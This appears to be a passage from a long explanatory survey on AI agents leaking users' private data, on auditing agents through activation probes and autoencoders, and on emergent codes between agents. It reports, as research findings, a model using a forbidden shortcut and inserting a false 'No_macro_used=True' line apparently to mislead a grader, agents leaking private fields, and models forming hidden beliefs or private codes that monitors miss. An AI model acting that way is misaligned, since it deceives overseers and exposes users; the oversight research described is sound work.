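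Two of the researchers checked samples of the model's verdicts by hand. About 12% of its confident flags were wrong, and it had missed a disclosure in 1.7% of the posts it cleared. To be cautious, the team had also thrown out 3,381 less confident flags, although about 59% of the ones they checked were right. Applying these rates to each group gives a rough corrected total:

- confident flags: 0.88 × 6,220 ≈ 5,470
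- less confident flags: 0.59 × 3,381 ≈ 1,990
- posts the model cleared: 0.017 × 33,480 ≈ 570

That makes about 8,000 posts, or 18% of the total instead of 14%. This checking doesn't show that the posts were true, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have made up some of the details. A post about the bankruptcy of an invented owner violates no one's privacy. If the owner is real but solvent, the complaint is that the post is false, which is closer to the Australian mayor's complaint.

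Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to disclose something about them. An increase of one standard deviation in resemblance was associated with a rise of 1.32 percentage points in the disclosure rate, roughly from 34.6% to 36%. The rise was 3.4 points among owners with ten tweets to compare, where the measure of resemblance is presumably more reliable. The files and conversations an agent has access to could explain both resemblance and disclosure, but the study can't establish this.

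Some of the accounts may have been people pretending to be agents. Luo and colleagues excluded 942 accounts whose timing looked human, for example because they went quiet overnight, and in a stricter test excluded 2,142 with irregular gaps between posts. The link between resemblance and disclosure barely changed. But timing can't identify owners who let their agents post on schedule and tell them what to write. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners of Moltbook agents, all of whom had given their agents guidance or source material. These owners may have steered their agents more than most, because they were enthusiasts and the researchers had picked some of them for the unusual things their agents wrote.

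Luo and colleagues collected only the site's first week of posts, from 27 January to 2 February 2026, when its users came mainly from cryptocurrency, AI and software development. Lai and colleagues followed the site until mid-June and found that individual agents' posts became less varied, which is one reason the first week may not be typical.

By two different measures, agents judged their owners much less often than they disclosed facts about them. A second model classed 36.9% of the disclosing posts as negative and 10.5% as mocking, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that owners hadn't ordered the posts. The mocking posts are better evidence of judgement, because a post about an owner's illness could count as negative without criticising anyone. There were about 650 mocking posts, or 1.5% of all posts. Hua, Lin and Hsieh, using different methods on a smaller sample from the same site,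 found evaluative remarks about the agent's own human in about 0.5% of posts.

Judging by broader studies of the site, a typical remark about "my human" is probably closer to a work diary entry than to a complaint. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 361,605 posts by topic and found that 6.7% of the topics concerned relations between AI and humans, and another 10% concerned human society. Of 300 posts coded by hand, 103 were about the agent's own work and 57 expressed care or concern. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) identified "human-centered assistance" as one of the site's six main themes and found its tone more positive than the mostly neutral average.

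Dube and colleagues also inspected the OpenClaw software that most of these agents run on. They concluded that an agent's posts depend mainly on what is in its context when it writes, including its identity file, instructions and stored memories. An agent may mention its owner's illness simply because a note about it was in the context, without having considered whether to tell anyone.

### Messages that stay inside a system

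When agents share a job, their messages to each other usually stay inside one company's system, and the user sees only the final result. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often those messages leak private information. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each, a coordinating agent and a worker agent had access to a store of private data, typically 29 fields, of which the task required about three. Any field outside the permitted set that appeared in a message counted as a leak. Across 4,979 runs with five models, agents leaked private data to each other in 68.8% of runs and in the final output in 27.2%.

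This definition of a leak is strict. If a clinic's scheduling agent sends a diagnosis to the clinic's billing agent, that counts as a leak even if no outsider sees it. Contextual integrity might permit that flow, depending on what the billing agent needs. The 68.8% also depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In separate tests of four popular agent frameworks, without an attacker, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked between agents. The attacks in half of the main scenarios do not explain the difference, although El Yagoubi and colleagues say they do. In their own breakdown, 69.3% of runs leaked without an attack and 66.3% leaked under the strongest attacks.

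The gap between internal messages and final output is more robust, because it appeared in all five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked between agents in 28.1% of runs and in its output in 3.3%. For Mistral Large, the figures were 96.2% and 47.5%. In 2,076 runs, agents leaked internally but the output was clean. These were 41.7% of all runs, although the paper describes the figure as the share of violations that output checks miss. About 3,430 runs had a leak somewhere, so checking only the output would have missed about 60% of them.

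A simple filter on the internal messages wouldn't help much. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by how their software had caught them, and 184 were paraphrases, such as "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code, which only a language model acting as judge caught. In a small trial, the team blocked or masked forbidden fields in messages between agents. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some tasks required the agents to share that information.

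### Whether it matters that the recipient is an agent

Internal messages might leak more because nobody filters them, or because models are less careful when they write to software. To separate the two, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, gave four models the same private data and the same privacy policy, and changed only the sentence that described the recipient. They also varied whether the model had to answer in ordinary text or in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read. These are the percentages of replies that leaked, over 3,464 replies:

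| Recipient | Plain text | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| A human user | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| An AI agent | 94.8% | 83.1% |

In plain text, the models leaked 11.5 percentage points more often to an agent, but in JSON the difference almost disappeared. The gap was widest in healthcare, where the leak rate rose from 59% to 83%. Leak rates were high overall because the researchers designed the requests to extract data. In a test without such pressure, the models leaked 12% of the time.

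The effect may not be specific to agents. A follow-up with GPT-4o added a human software engineer as a recipient. The model leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The difference between engineer and agent was not statistically significant (p = 0.259), so any technical-sounding recipient may make the model less cautious. With 100 scenarios, though, the test could have missed a small real difference. Llama 3.3 showed the largest gap in the main experiment, 23 points, but the follow-up didn't confirm it.

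GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other models in these two experiments were well out of date by late 2026, so the percentages don't describe the assistants people use now. But researchers have since found related failures in newer models. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play two people, one holding private information and the other asking for it. The models shared the information with people who had a right to it and needed it, but also with people who had no right to it.

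### How the terms of sharing get lost

An agent that shares private information can also say how it may be used. Dana's assistant might write to a hotel's agent, "She has a heart condition, for the night staff only." If the hotel's agent shortens this to "Guest has a heart condition" for the next agent, the message no longer shows that the information was meant only for the night staff.

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of handover with GPT-5-mini and two open models. The researchers scored how well the restrictions survived, with 1 meaning that every restriction was kept word for word. Summaries of unlimited length scored about 0.80. Capping them at 25 words lowered the score to about 0.57, while the facts needed for the task survived almost completely.

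The wording of a restriction strongly affected how often the next agent leaked the private fact. With a vague restriction such as "use discretion", GPT-5-mini revealed it in 73% of cases, and the other two models did so in 50% and 38%. With an explicit restriction, all three leaked in under 15% of cases. Attaching a correct list of who may see what, as a separate field, cut leaks to zero in 48 trials on each of the two models tested most fully. When the researchers deliberately put errors in the list, leaks rose to 44 out of 48, so the method depends on the list being correct. Handovers aren't the only cause of leaks, since a single agent that could see every restriction in full leaked even more often.

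An agent that has been told what it may share still has to keep track of who knows what. Psychologists call the ability to represent other people's knowledge and beliefs theory of mind. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 160 workplace scenarios with three to five agents, who could write to the whole group or privately to selected members. In one, a personnel agent has to help a manager's agent and a finance agent plan layoffs without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. Each agent has explicit instructions about what it may share.

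GPT-5 scored highest of the six models, at 62%. The score combines avoiding serious leaks with sharing what colleagues need, asking the right agent for missing facts, and doing so quickly, so it isn't a leak rate. All the models were poor at asking. For leaks alone, prompting GPT-4o to track the other agents' beliefs cut its rate of critical violations from 9.9% to 2.7%, so part of the problem was that the model didn't track those beliefs unless told to. Dana's assistant has a harder task than these agents because nobody has given it a list of what the hotel may know.

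Another approach is to check each message before an agent sends it. In *Judging Before Propagation* (2026), a language model receives the proposed wording, the relevant norms and a history of what the recipient has already been told, and decides how much detail to allow. The history matters because a request that is harmless alone may let the recipient infer more when combined with earlier messages. But the history covers only what passed through the system, and the hotel may have learned about Dana elsewhere.

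### What a reader would catch

Suppose Dana's assistant reports, "Booked: ground floor, two beds, Friday to Sunday." Someone who checks only this output will find nothing wrong, whichever of the four messages the assistant sent to get the room. It doesn't show whether the hotel learned about her heart, or whether the assistant told the hotel to hold its price.

A careful reader with the full exchange would notice a mention of the heart condition, even in a paraphrase that a keyword search would miss. They would need Dana's instructions only to decide whether sharing it was proper. They would also notice "She gives in if you wait", but couldn't tell whether it was true. Without Dana's medical file, they would probably miss the hint in "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital". They would also miss that an agent had dropped "for the night staff only" from a handover note, unless they compared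 the note with the original message.

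## Reading an agent's internal model of its user

Dana's assistant might write "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital" because it read her medical file, or because it read a note saying she dislikes lifts and wants to visit an aunt in hospital. An auditor who could find out what the assistant's language model represented about Dana as it wrote the message would have evidence beyond the message and her files.

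A model's activations can contain information that its text doesn't. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) studied how models answer questions when the user has already said which way they lean. On public policy, the model Ministral almost always sided with the user. A simple classifier could still predict from Ministral's activations which side the model itself favoured, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%.

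Such a difference doesn't prove misconduct. If the assistant represents Dana as ill and writes only "A room with two beds, Friday to Sunday, please", it is being discreet, as she would probably want. It is more suspicious if the assistant writes "She gives in if you wait" and an auditor finds no such estimate of her in its notes or activations, because the assistant may have made the remark up.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read the assistant's activations to learn what it makes of its user. Asking the assistant would be simpler, but they point out that language models are very unreliable at explaining their own output and often give convincing, false accounts.

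### How to build a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as a user's age group, from a model's activations. Chen and colleagues built probes for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now long out of date, in five steps.

1. They collected labelled conversations. No suitable public set existed, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced 13,900 conversations. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the attribute from the text. It agreed with the label 88% to 95% of the time for three of the attributes and couldn't reliably judge education.
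2. They recorded activations. To the end of each conversation they added words such as "I think the age of this user is", and saved the 5,120 numbers that each layer of the model computed at the last word.
3. They trained a classifier for each category, such as "older adult". It multiplies each of the 5,120 numbers x by a weight θ, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)). Training adjusts the weights until p is high for older adults and low for everyone else. The weights also define a direction, and activations that lie further along it get a higher p.
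4. They tested the probes on the fifth of the conversations they had held back. The best accuracy was 98% for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.
5. They changed the activations. While the model was answering a question, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations and checked whether the answer changed to match.

For this last step, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then judged which of two answers came from the model pushed towards, for example, "older adult" and which from the model pushed towards "adolescent". It was right for 80% to 93% of the questions, depending on the attribute. A second set of probes, which used activations from the end of the user's message, raised this to between 93% and 100%. Some of the effects would matter to anyone using a travel assistant.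 The model had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but said there weren't any when the researchers pushed it towards "low socioeconomic status".

Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that displayed the model's estimates beside the chat and let people correct them. Nineteen people tried it, and after six turns of conversation the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. But all 19 had been to college and nearly all were under 35. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have been more accurate, at about 86%.

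In one case, the dashboard mistakenly showed a male participant as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. The estimate of his gender was wrong, but it apparently matched how the model was treating him, which is what an auditor wants to know. Five of the 19 participants found the display uncomfortable, although one participant said of the hidden estimates, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

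### What a probe's score leaves open

High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model inferred anything about its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on short runs of words from Chen and colleagues' conversations, without using the activations. The classifier reached 92% to 98% accuracy, and every score from the main set of probes fell within the classifier's margin of error. The role-players had written their conversations to reveal the attribute, so a probe could score well only because the activations encoded the words. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

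Garg's remedy is to measure a probe against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole input:

share of the available gain = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Some published probes do well on this measure. Researchers trained probes on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, no better than chance. With the ceiling set at 1, the probes achieved (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94 of the possible gain over that classifier.

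The same caution applies to Dana. While her medical file is in the assistant's context, a word search will find the diagnosis. A probe will probably find it too, but that may show only that the file was open. An auditor would learn more by probing the hotel's agent, which has seen only the request "Ground floor, please, and near a hospital".

Probes trained on staged conversations can also perform poorly on natural ones. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Part of the drop may come from a change in what counted as the right answer, but an auditor who tested a probe only on staged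 conversations would still overestimate its accuracy on natural ones.

To label natural conversations, Holmov and colleagues gave three small open models multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes from gender and income to whether the person meant harm. Nearly half of the roughly 58,000 conversations were real chats, and the rest were attempts to get a model to misbehave. Each model's answers became the labels, so the probe's target was what the model inferred about the user, whether or not it was correct.

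The team then trained a method for compressing a model's activations into 128 numbers and writing them into a second copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained it until the second copy gave nearly the same answers about the user as the first. The copy had no other source, so whatever it got right about the user had passed through those 128 numbers. Editing the numbers flipped Llama's answer about a chosen attribute in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for edits to the full activations and 13% for random edits of the same size. But the edits also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

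An audit using this method would miss a model that hid its estimate of a user when asked, because the labels would contain the false answer and the probe would learn to reproduce it.

Probes in general face three other objections.

- A fact may be present in the activations without affecting anything the model does. Changing the activations tests this, although pushing a model towards "older adult" might produce advice for the elderly even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to keep track of its user. Holmov and colleagues have a stronger test, because they kept a set of harmful requests fixed and changed only the represented intent of the user. Llama refused 98% of the requests before the change and 62% after it. Changing the user's represented gender did no more than a random edit.
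- A flexible enough probe can learn the task itself, whatever the model represents. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Garg cites, proposed control tasks, in which researchers give the examples arbitrary labels and train the same probe on those. If it still does well, its score on the real labels says little about the model. This catches memorising, but it doesn't catch a probe that relies on telltale words, so Garg's floor is needed as well.
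- A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. None of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes is a heart condition, and none is a tendency to give in when the other side waits. An auditor could train a probe for either, but would first have to suspect it and then find or write enough examples.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers have tried to avoid the need for labels by training language models to describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called the oracle, to answer questions about activations. The researchers copy activations from the model under study into placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in plain English. The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether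 a review is positive), and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the position the activations came from.

One of their tests resembles the case of an assistant that hides what it believes about its user. Other researchers had trained models to answer as if the user were a particular gender but deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender more accurately than earlier tools that work from activations, but it was far from reliable in general. On a test in which models hinted at a secret word without ever using it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool of that type.

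An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, which is a new form of Garg's problem. The wording of the question can also mislead an oracle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10%. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently invented a reason about memorable brand names. If an auditor asks "Does the assistant think Dana is a pushover?", the oracle may invent a story based on that suggestion.

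Anthropic's natural language autoencoder works without a question. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² small. According to Anthropic, the check is indirect because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade the description itself. By the end of training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

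Accurate rebuilding doesn't guarantee a true description, or even a readable one. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the rebuilding improved, because the two models had learned a private code. The researchers prevented this by first training the pair on ordinary summaries of text. When they paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, the second model could still rebuild the activations nearly as well, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

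The best example is a false belief about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions showed the model treating one such user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue the user gave. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They traced the fault to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Nobody reading the conversation would have guessed that the model had formed this belief, and an auditor using probes would have needed a probe for native language to detect it.

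The tool can also reveal how a model pictures an overseer. Claude Mythos Preview once used a forbidden programming shortcut, a macro, and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model meant this line to mislead a grader, although its written output never mentioned a grader.

The descriptions also contain plenty of inventions, including quotes that aren't in the text and sources it never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring words. If the descriptions of the assistant's activations kept mentioning a guest with a health problem, an auditor could take that as a serious lead, but a single mention of a particular heart drug would be very weak evidence. The researchers based these findings on claims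 about the text, which they could check, and had no such check for claims about what the model believed.

The tool can also miss things. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it might be facing a test, but the descriptions didn't mention this even when they came from neighbouring words. To estimate how often the tool misses a belief, an auditor can train a model to hold a known belief and count how often the tool finds it, much as with planted messages. The experiment with the user's gender worked this way. The builders of those models mixed a large share of ordinary chat into the training to make the planted belief less conspicuous.

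Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models may put less of their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

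### Comparing the sender, the message and the receiver

These tools would let an auditor check more than the text of a message. The auditor would estimate what the assistant represents about Dana as it writes, read the message, and estimate what the hotel's agent represents about her before and after receiving it. The difference between the last two estimates measures what the message conveyed to that agent, which the auditor would otherwise have to guess.

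Suppose one guest in twenty has a heart condition, and assistants ask for the ground floor near a hospital for 90% of those guests and 10% of the others. A hotel agent that drew exactly the right conclusion from the request would raise its estimate from 5% to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

A real agent might jump to 80%, or might not react at all. Here is how an auditor could interpret some of the combinations:

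| Assistant's estimate that Dana is ill | Message | Hotel agent's estimate afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Two beds | No change | The assistant kept the diagnosis to itself |
| High | Ground floor, near a hospital | Rises | The hint reached the hotel |
| High | Ground floor, near a hospital | No change | This agent missed a hint that another might catch |
| Low | Ground floor, near a hospital | Rises | The hotel's agent drew a conclusion that the assistant hadn't |

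The last row would describe Dana visiting her aunt. The assistant has disclosed no illness, but Dana may still pay more for her room because the hotel's agent has inferred that she is ill.

The auditor shouldn't take the percentages literally, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their tool's readings support comparisons between conditions but not absolute estimates. It would be safer to run the hotel's agent many times with the request and many times with a neutral message, then compare the readings. A reading of "male" for Dana might also be just a default. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average user that their three models represented, it came out male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence.

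To find out whether the diagnosis caused the request, the auditor can delete the diagnosis from a copy of Dana's file, run the assistant again several times, and see whether it still asks for the ground floor. This test takes less work than reading the model's activations, requires only the assistant and its files, and may well be the better first step.

Existing probes also describe the wrong person, because they estimate attributes of the user a model is talking to. The hotel's agent is talking to Dana's assistant, and the two agents only mention Dana. A probe for beliefs about an absent guest would need its own training conversations, and each model would need its own probe. Holmov and colleagues tried transferring user estimates from one model to another by rotating the 128 numbers to fit. When the two models' estimates of a user differed, the second model's estimate changed to match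 the first's in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The models evidently represent users somewhat similarly, but not enough for an auditor to reuse the assistant's probe on the hotel's agent.

Most auditors don't have the access this takes. For each agent, they need the exact version of the model, permission to record its activations, and everything in its context at the time, which means Dana's file for the assistant and the pricing rules for the hotel's agent. Companies that rent out models over the internet normally return text, not activations. If the two agents use models from different makers, both makers have to cooperate. Nobody needs to have stored the activations, because an auditor can recompute them from the same text and model, but that fails once a company has deleted the text or withdrawn the model. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that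 METR's report on the Hugging Face attack never mentions activations, and that its investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

None of these studies carried out the full comparison between two agents. Chen and colleagues and Holmov and colleagues each looked at what a model represents about the person it is talking to. In the transfer experiment, the researchers moved the numbers across themselves, so no agent wrote or read a message. In July 2026, Steinhardt's *Foundation Models for Oversight* still listed a simpler question among those overseers would ideally like to ask: whether a model treats a user differently once it infers something about their identity.

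A laboratory version looks feasible now. Researchers could have two open models play the assistant and the hotel, invent a few thousand guests with and without heart conditions, and record both sides, without exposing any real person's illness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for several open models, which would save some of the work. The results would apply only to those models and invented guests, and the hotel that Dana books may well use neither model. The design also depends on the agents exchanging readable messages rather than internal vectors or a code of their own.

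## Codes that agents invent from scratch

An emergent code is a set of signals whose meanings agents settled among themselves. If Dana's assistant sent the hotel's agent the message "BA" in such a code, an auditor could have a complete and genuine copy of the message and still not know what it conveys about Dana. Researchers mostly study these codes in small games, where they know what the sender saw and can check what each signal stands for.

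### A signalling game about a hotel guest

The philosopher David Lewis described the standard game in 1969. A sender sees some state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both win if the action fits the state. The signals have no meaning at the start, so the players can do better than chance only if they come to use them consistently.

In a version of the game about people, the sender sees a guest who is patient or impatient and has a large or small budget. The four kinds of guest are equally common. The sender sends AA, AB, BA or BB, and the receiver has to name the kind of guest. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the time.

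Simple reinforcement can turn the signals into a code. For each kind of guest, the sender starts every signal at a weight of 1 and picks signals with probability proportional to their weights. For each signal, the receiver does the same with the four kinds of guest. After a win, each player adds 1 to the weight of the choice it just made.

Say the guest is impatient with a large budget, the sender happens to send BA, and the receiver happens to guess right. The next time such a guest appears, the sender will choose BA with probability 2/5 instead of 1/4, and after BA the receiver will make the right guess with probability 2/5. Their chance of winning with this kind of guest is now

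2/5 × 2/5 + 3 × (1/5 × 1/4) = 0.31,

where the first term covers BA and the second covers the other three signals. The win also makes BA slightly worse for the other guests, because the receiver now names each of them after BA only one time in five. The other kinds of guest therefore tend to end up with other signals, although two kinds can get stuck sharing one.

Nobody chose BA to mean an impatient guest with money. It came to mean that because the first lucky guess happened to follow BA, and AB might have acquired the meaning if the guess had followed it instead.

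### Codes with parts and codes without

There are 24 ways to assign four two-letter signals to four kinds of guest so that each signal identifies one kind. In eight of these codes, one letter gives the guest's patience and the other gives the budget. These eight are compositional, meaning that each part of a message has its own meaning and the parts together determine the meaning of the whole. In the other 16, one letter still gives one attribute, but the meaning of the other letter depends on that attribute. For example, A might mean a large budget if the guest is patient and a small one if the guest is impatient. All 24 codes earn the same reward, so the game itself doesn't favour those that an outsider could learn easily.

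The difference between compositional codes and holistic ones, in which only the whole signal has meaning, matters more as descriptions get richer. With three attributes of four values each, there are 64 kinds of guest. An auditor has to learn 64 associations to read a holistic code but only 12 (4 + 4 + 4) to read a compositional one, and those 12 would also let the auditor read a message about a kind of guest who never appeared in the sample. But compositional codes are rare among the possible codes. If messages consist of three symbols from an alphabet of four, only about 83,000 of the roughly 10⁸⁹ error-free codes give each attribute its own position.

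That count doesn't show which codes agents will find. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, using 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style. One small neural network, the answerer, saw an object, and another, the asker, had to report two of its attributes. Each network sent two symbols. Both began with random settings, and training made the symbols in a successful dialogue more likely and those in a failed one less likely. The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest.

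| Symbols available to the asker | Symbols available to the answerer | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three pairs of agents were right every time on the objects they had trained on. With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own two-number codes. A red filled triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. Even with 12 symbols, one for each colour, shape and style, the meaning of a symbol depended on the question and the round.

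A compositional code appeared only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Even then, "1" meant blue after a question about colour and triangle after a question about shape, so an auditor with only the answerer's half of the log couldn't have read it.

These results suggest that agents develop a readable code only when designers impose restrictions. The compositional code also worked best with new objects, so designers would have their own reason to impose those restrictions, but only if their agents often face new combinations.

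### How compositional is a code?

The usual measure of compositionality is topographic similarity. It is the rank correlation, across all pairs of guests, between the number of attributes on which two guests differ and the number of positions at which their signals differ. It is high when similar guests get similar signals. In the game with four kinds of guest, the eight compositional codes score 1 and the other 16 score −0.5.

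A code made of meaningful parts can still score low, because the measure makes no allowance for synonyms or free word order (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025). If the agents sometimes send the patience symbol first and sometimes last, the score drops even though every symbol keeps its meaning. *Shaping Shared Languages*, the 2025 paper, therefore reports separate measures of synonymy, of symbols with several meanings, and of freedom in word order.

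The score also depends on which attributes the researcher counted. If agents sort guests by arrival time and length of stay, but an auditor scores their code against patience and budget, a perfectly systematic code could look random.

### Signals that nobody acts on

A code can also look meaningful when the agents aren't communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means a message changes what the other agent does.

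An agent's messages can predict its own actions even when the other agent learns nothing from them. In one experiment, two networks exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Both could see the payoffs for each pair of actions, which changed randomly every round. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, clearly more than for random messages. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, the figure was almost the same, at 0.198.

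Those announcements couldn't have helped anyone, because nobody received them. They arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose its actions and its messages. Those layers had to sort situations by the best action, and the messages picked up this sorting as a by-product. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for actions and messages, the figure fell to 0.028. In the ordinary version of the game, where messages did arrive, changing a message had almost no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The receivers could already predict most of what they needed from the payoffs.

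An auditor might notice that an assistant's odd symbol appears mostly in messages about impatient guests. That would show positive signalling, but the hotel's agent might ignore the symbol. To find out, the auditor would have to change only the symbol and see whether the price changes. Lowe and colleagues call their measure of this effect the causal influence of communication. They warn against blanking out the message, because networks can behave strangely on unfamiliar input and a blank might change the price for that reason alone. It is safer to substitute another message that the agent might have received.

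Without such an intervention, an auditor could easily miss that an agent is listening. For example, the hotel's agent might respond to the symbol by raising the price when the hotel is nearly full and lowering it when the hotel is nearly empty. Over the year, the symbol and the price could be uncorrelated even though the agent reacts to the symbol every time.

A lack of listening excuses the assistant if Dana's complaint is about paying more, because the symbol didn't affect her price. She can still object to the hotel having the information, since the symbol is in its records and somebody could decode it later. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also defines listening more broadly, to include processing a message and then disregarding it, which a test based on prices alone wouldn't detect.

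### When the code is about something else

An auditor can also misunderstand what a code is about. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender and a receiver looked at the same two photographs, each of a different kind of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender used one of 100 symbols to tell the receiver which one was the target. An auditor could easily mistake these symbols for names of kinds of things.

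The researchers checked this by comparing which pictures each network treated as similar. In successful runs, the sender and receiver agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but their correlation with the original image data, which did reflect the kinds of things shown, was only 0.33. The sender treated two photographs of avocados as unlike each other, and a cabin in a field as very similar to a telephone.

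When the researchers replaced the photographs with random noise, the networks still picked the right picture 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A harder version of the game showed the two networks different photographs of the same two things, to push them towards general concepts. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded, and the best pair of networks still scored 87% on noise. The researchers also swapped which of two noise pictures was the target, and the symbol changed in more than 99% of cases, which suggests that the symbols compared the two pictures rather than naming either one. A follow-up, *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), notes that agents can win such games with something like a hash code, a short fingerprint computed from low-level details of an image.

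An auditor of travel assistants could make the same mistake. A symbol that usually accompanies impatient guests might actually reflect how short their emails are. Both readings would fit most guests, so the auditor could distinguish them by testing invented guests who are patient but write short emails, much as Bouchacourt and Baroni used noise.

### The Facebook bots of 2017

In the best-known case of bots inventing a language, the bots were first trained on English. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The team trained a network to imitate these dialogues, then had it negotiate with another copy of itself and rewarded it for the value of the items it won.

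When both copies learned from the reward, their language drifted away from English. The team therefore kept one copy fixed and trained the other on human dialogues again after every four reward-based updates. Facebook explained this in its June 2017 announcement, and hardly anyone was alarmed.

The following month, news stories reported that researchers had hurriedly abandoned the project after discovering that the bots had a private language. The fact-checking site Snopes reprinted a widely shared sample, in which a bot called Alice wrote, in part, "Balls have zero to me to me to me". Mike Lewis told the site, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had stopped the runs that produced such text because it wanted bots that could talk to people. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reported that Dhruv Batra, another of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity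 and irresponsible".

The stories correctly reported that the language had drifted and that the team had stopped the runs, but they were wrong about why. They also treated the drift as a surprise, though researchers already expected it when a reward takes no account of English. Batra suggested that repetition could act as a number, so that saying "the" five times might mean five copies of an item. This reading is plausible, but confirming it would take a test like Lowe and colleagues', in which researchers change the number of repeats and see whether the other bot asks for a different share.

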